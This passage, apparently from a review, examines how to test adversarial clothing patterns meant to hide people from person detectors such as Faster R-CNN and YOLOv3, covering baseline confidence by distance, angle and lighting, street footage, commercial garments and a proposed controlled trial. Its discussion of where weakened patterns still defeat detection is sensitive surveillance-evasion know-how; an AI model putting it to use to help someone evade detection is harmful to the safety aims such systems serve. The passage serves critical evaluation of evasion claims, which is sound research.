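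They first filmed a person standing still for one minute in each of 72 arrangements: three distances from 2.5 to 10 m, eight body angles and three camera heights from 0.6 to 2.4 m. They repeated this in the morning, in the afternoon, at night and in a laboratory. They report that Faster R-CNN's average confidence stayed between 0.99 and 1.0 in daylight but ranged from 0.55 to 1.0 at night. For example, with the camera at 1.8 m and the person 5 m away, the night-time average was 1.0 from the front and the back but 0.55 and 0.57 from the two sides.

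YOLOv3's confidence varied more, even in the morning. With the camera at a height of 1.8 m, its average confidence was at least 0.92 at every body angle when the person stood 2.5 m away. At 10 m, it was between 0.31 and 0.63 at six angles and zero from the two sides, presumably because YOLOv3 drew no person box. With a confidence threshold of 0.5, a test of an adversarial pattern at 10 m would record many misses that the pattern had not caused.

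The group then used 17 recordings from Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, Broadway in New York and Castro Street in San Francisco, each about four hours long and made at different times of day. They ran the detectors on one frame every two seconds and, for each pixel, averaged the confidence of all person boxes that covered it. In all three places the average varied with position in the picture. At Shibuya Crossing it was low far from the camera and close to it, where a pole partly hid passersby.

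These averages include only the people the detector found, so they don't measure its detection rate. A place where the detector missed nine people out of ten could still have a high average if it was confident about the tenth. To calculate a miss rate, someone would have to mark every person in a sample of frames.

The measurements show why the position used in a test matters. Suppose a worn or blurred pattern can still cut the odds of a detection score (the score divided by one minus the score) to a third of their usual value. A person who would score 0.55 without the pattern then scores 0.29, below a threshold of 0.5, while a person who would score 0.99 still scores 0.97. The same weakened pattern can therefore hide someone at one spot but fail to hide them a few metres away.

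### Installed systems and garments on sale

A test on an installed system would include settings that laboratory studies omit or that researchers choose themselves, such as which video stream the detector receives, which parts of the picture it ignores and how many detections trigger an alarm. The Beihang group filmed its patterned clothing with a surveillance camera but chose the detectors itself. Shams and colleagues analysed real street footage but did not test adversarial patterns in it. Neither study shows how often an installed system would miss someone in patterned clothing.

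A claim that a garment on sale hides its wearer needs the same evidence as a claim about a laboratory pattern. A demonstration video can show that one detector missed the wearer at least once, but not how many attempts failed, what threshold the software used, or whether the detector would have missed the same person in a plain shirt. A press report that repeats the maker's success rate adds no new measurement. The detector's age also matters, because a pattern that hides people from an old model may fail against a newer one.

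Nguyen and colleagues write that a 3D-printed face mask on sale to the public will mostly get its wearer past biometric scanners, but the claim is untested and they give no success rate. They also caution that accessories designed by hand, without an optimisation program, usually work only against simple detection and identification software.

None of APRICOT, REAP, AdvScene and the street study is a controlled trial of adversarial clothing on a surveillance system in normal use. In such a trial, different people would walk the same routes in the garment and in ordinary clothes, in random order and at several times of day. The operator's settings would stay fixed, and the researchers would report every walk, including those in which the garment failed. If the system missed 20% of walks in ordinary clothes and 50% in the garment, about 40 walks of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting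 the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
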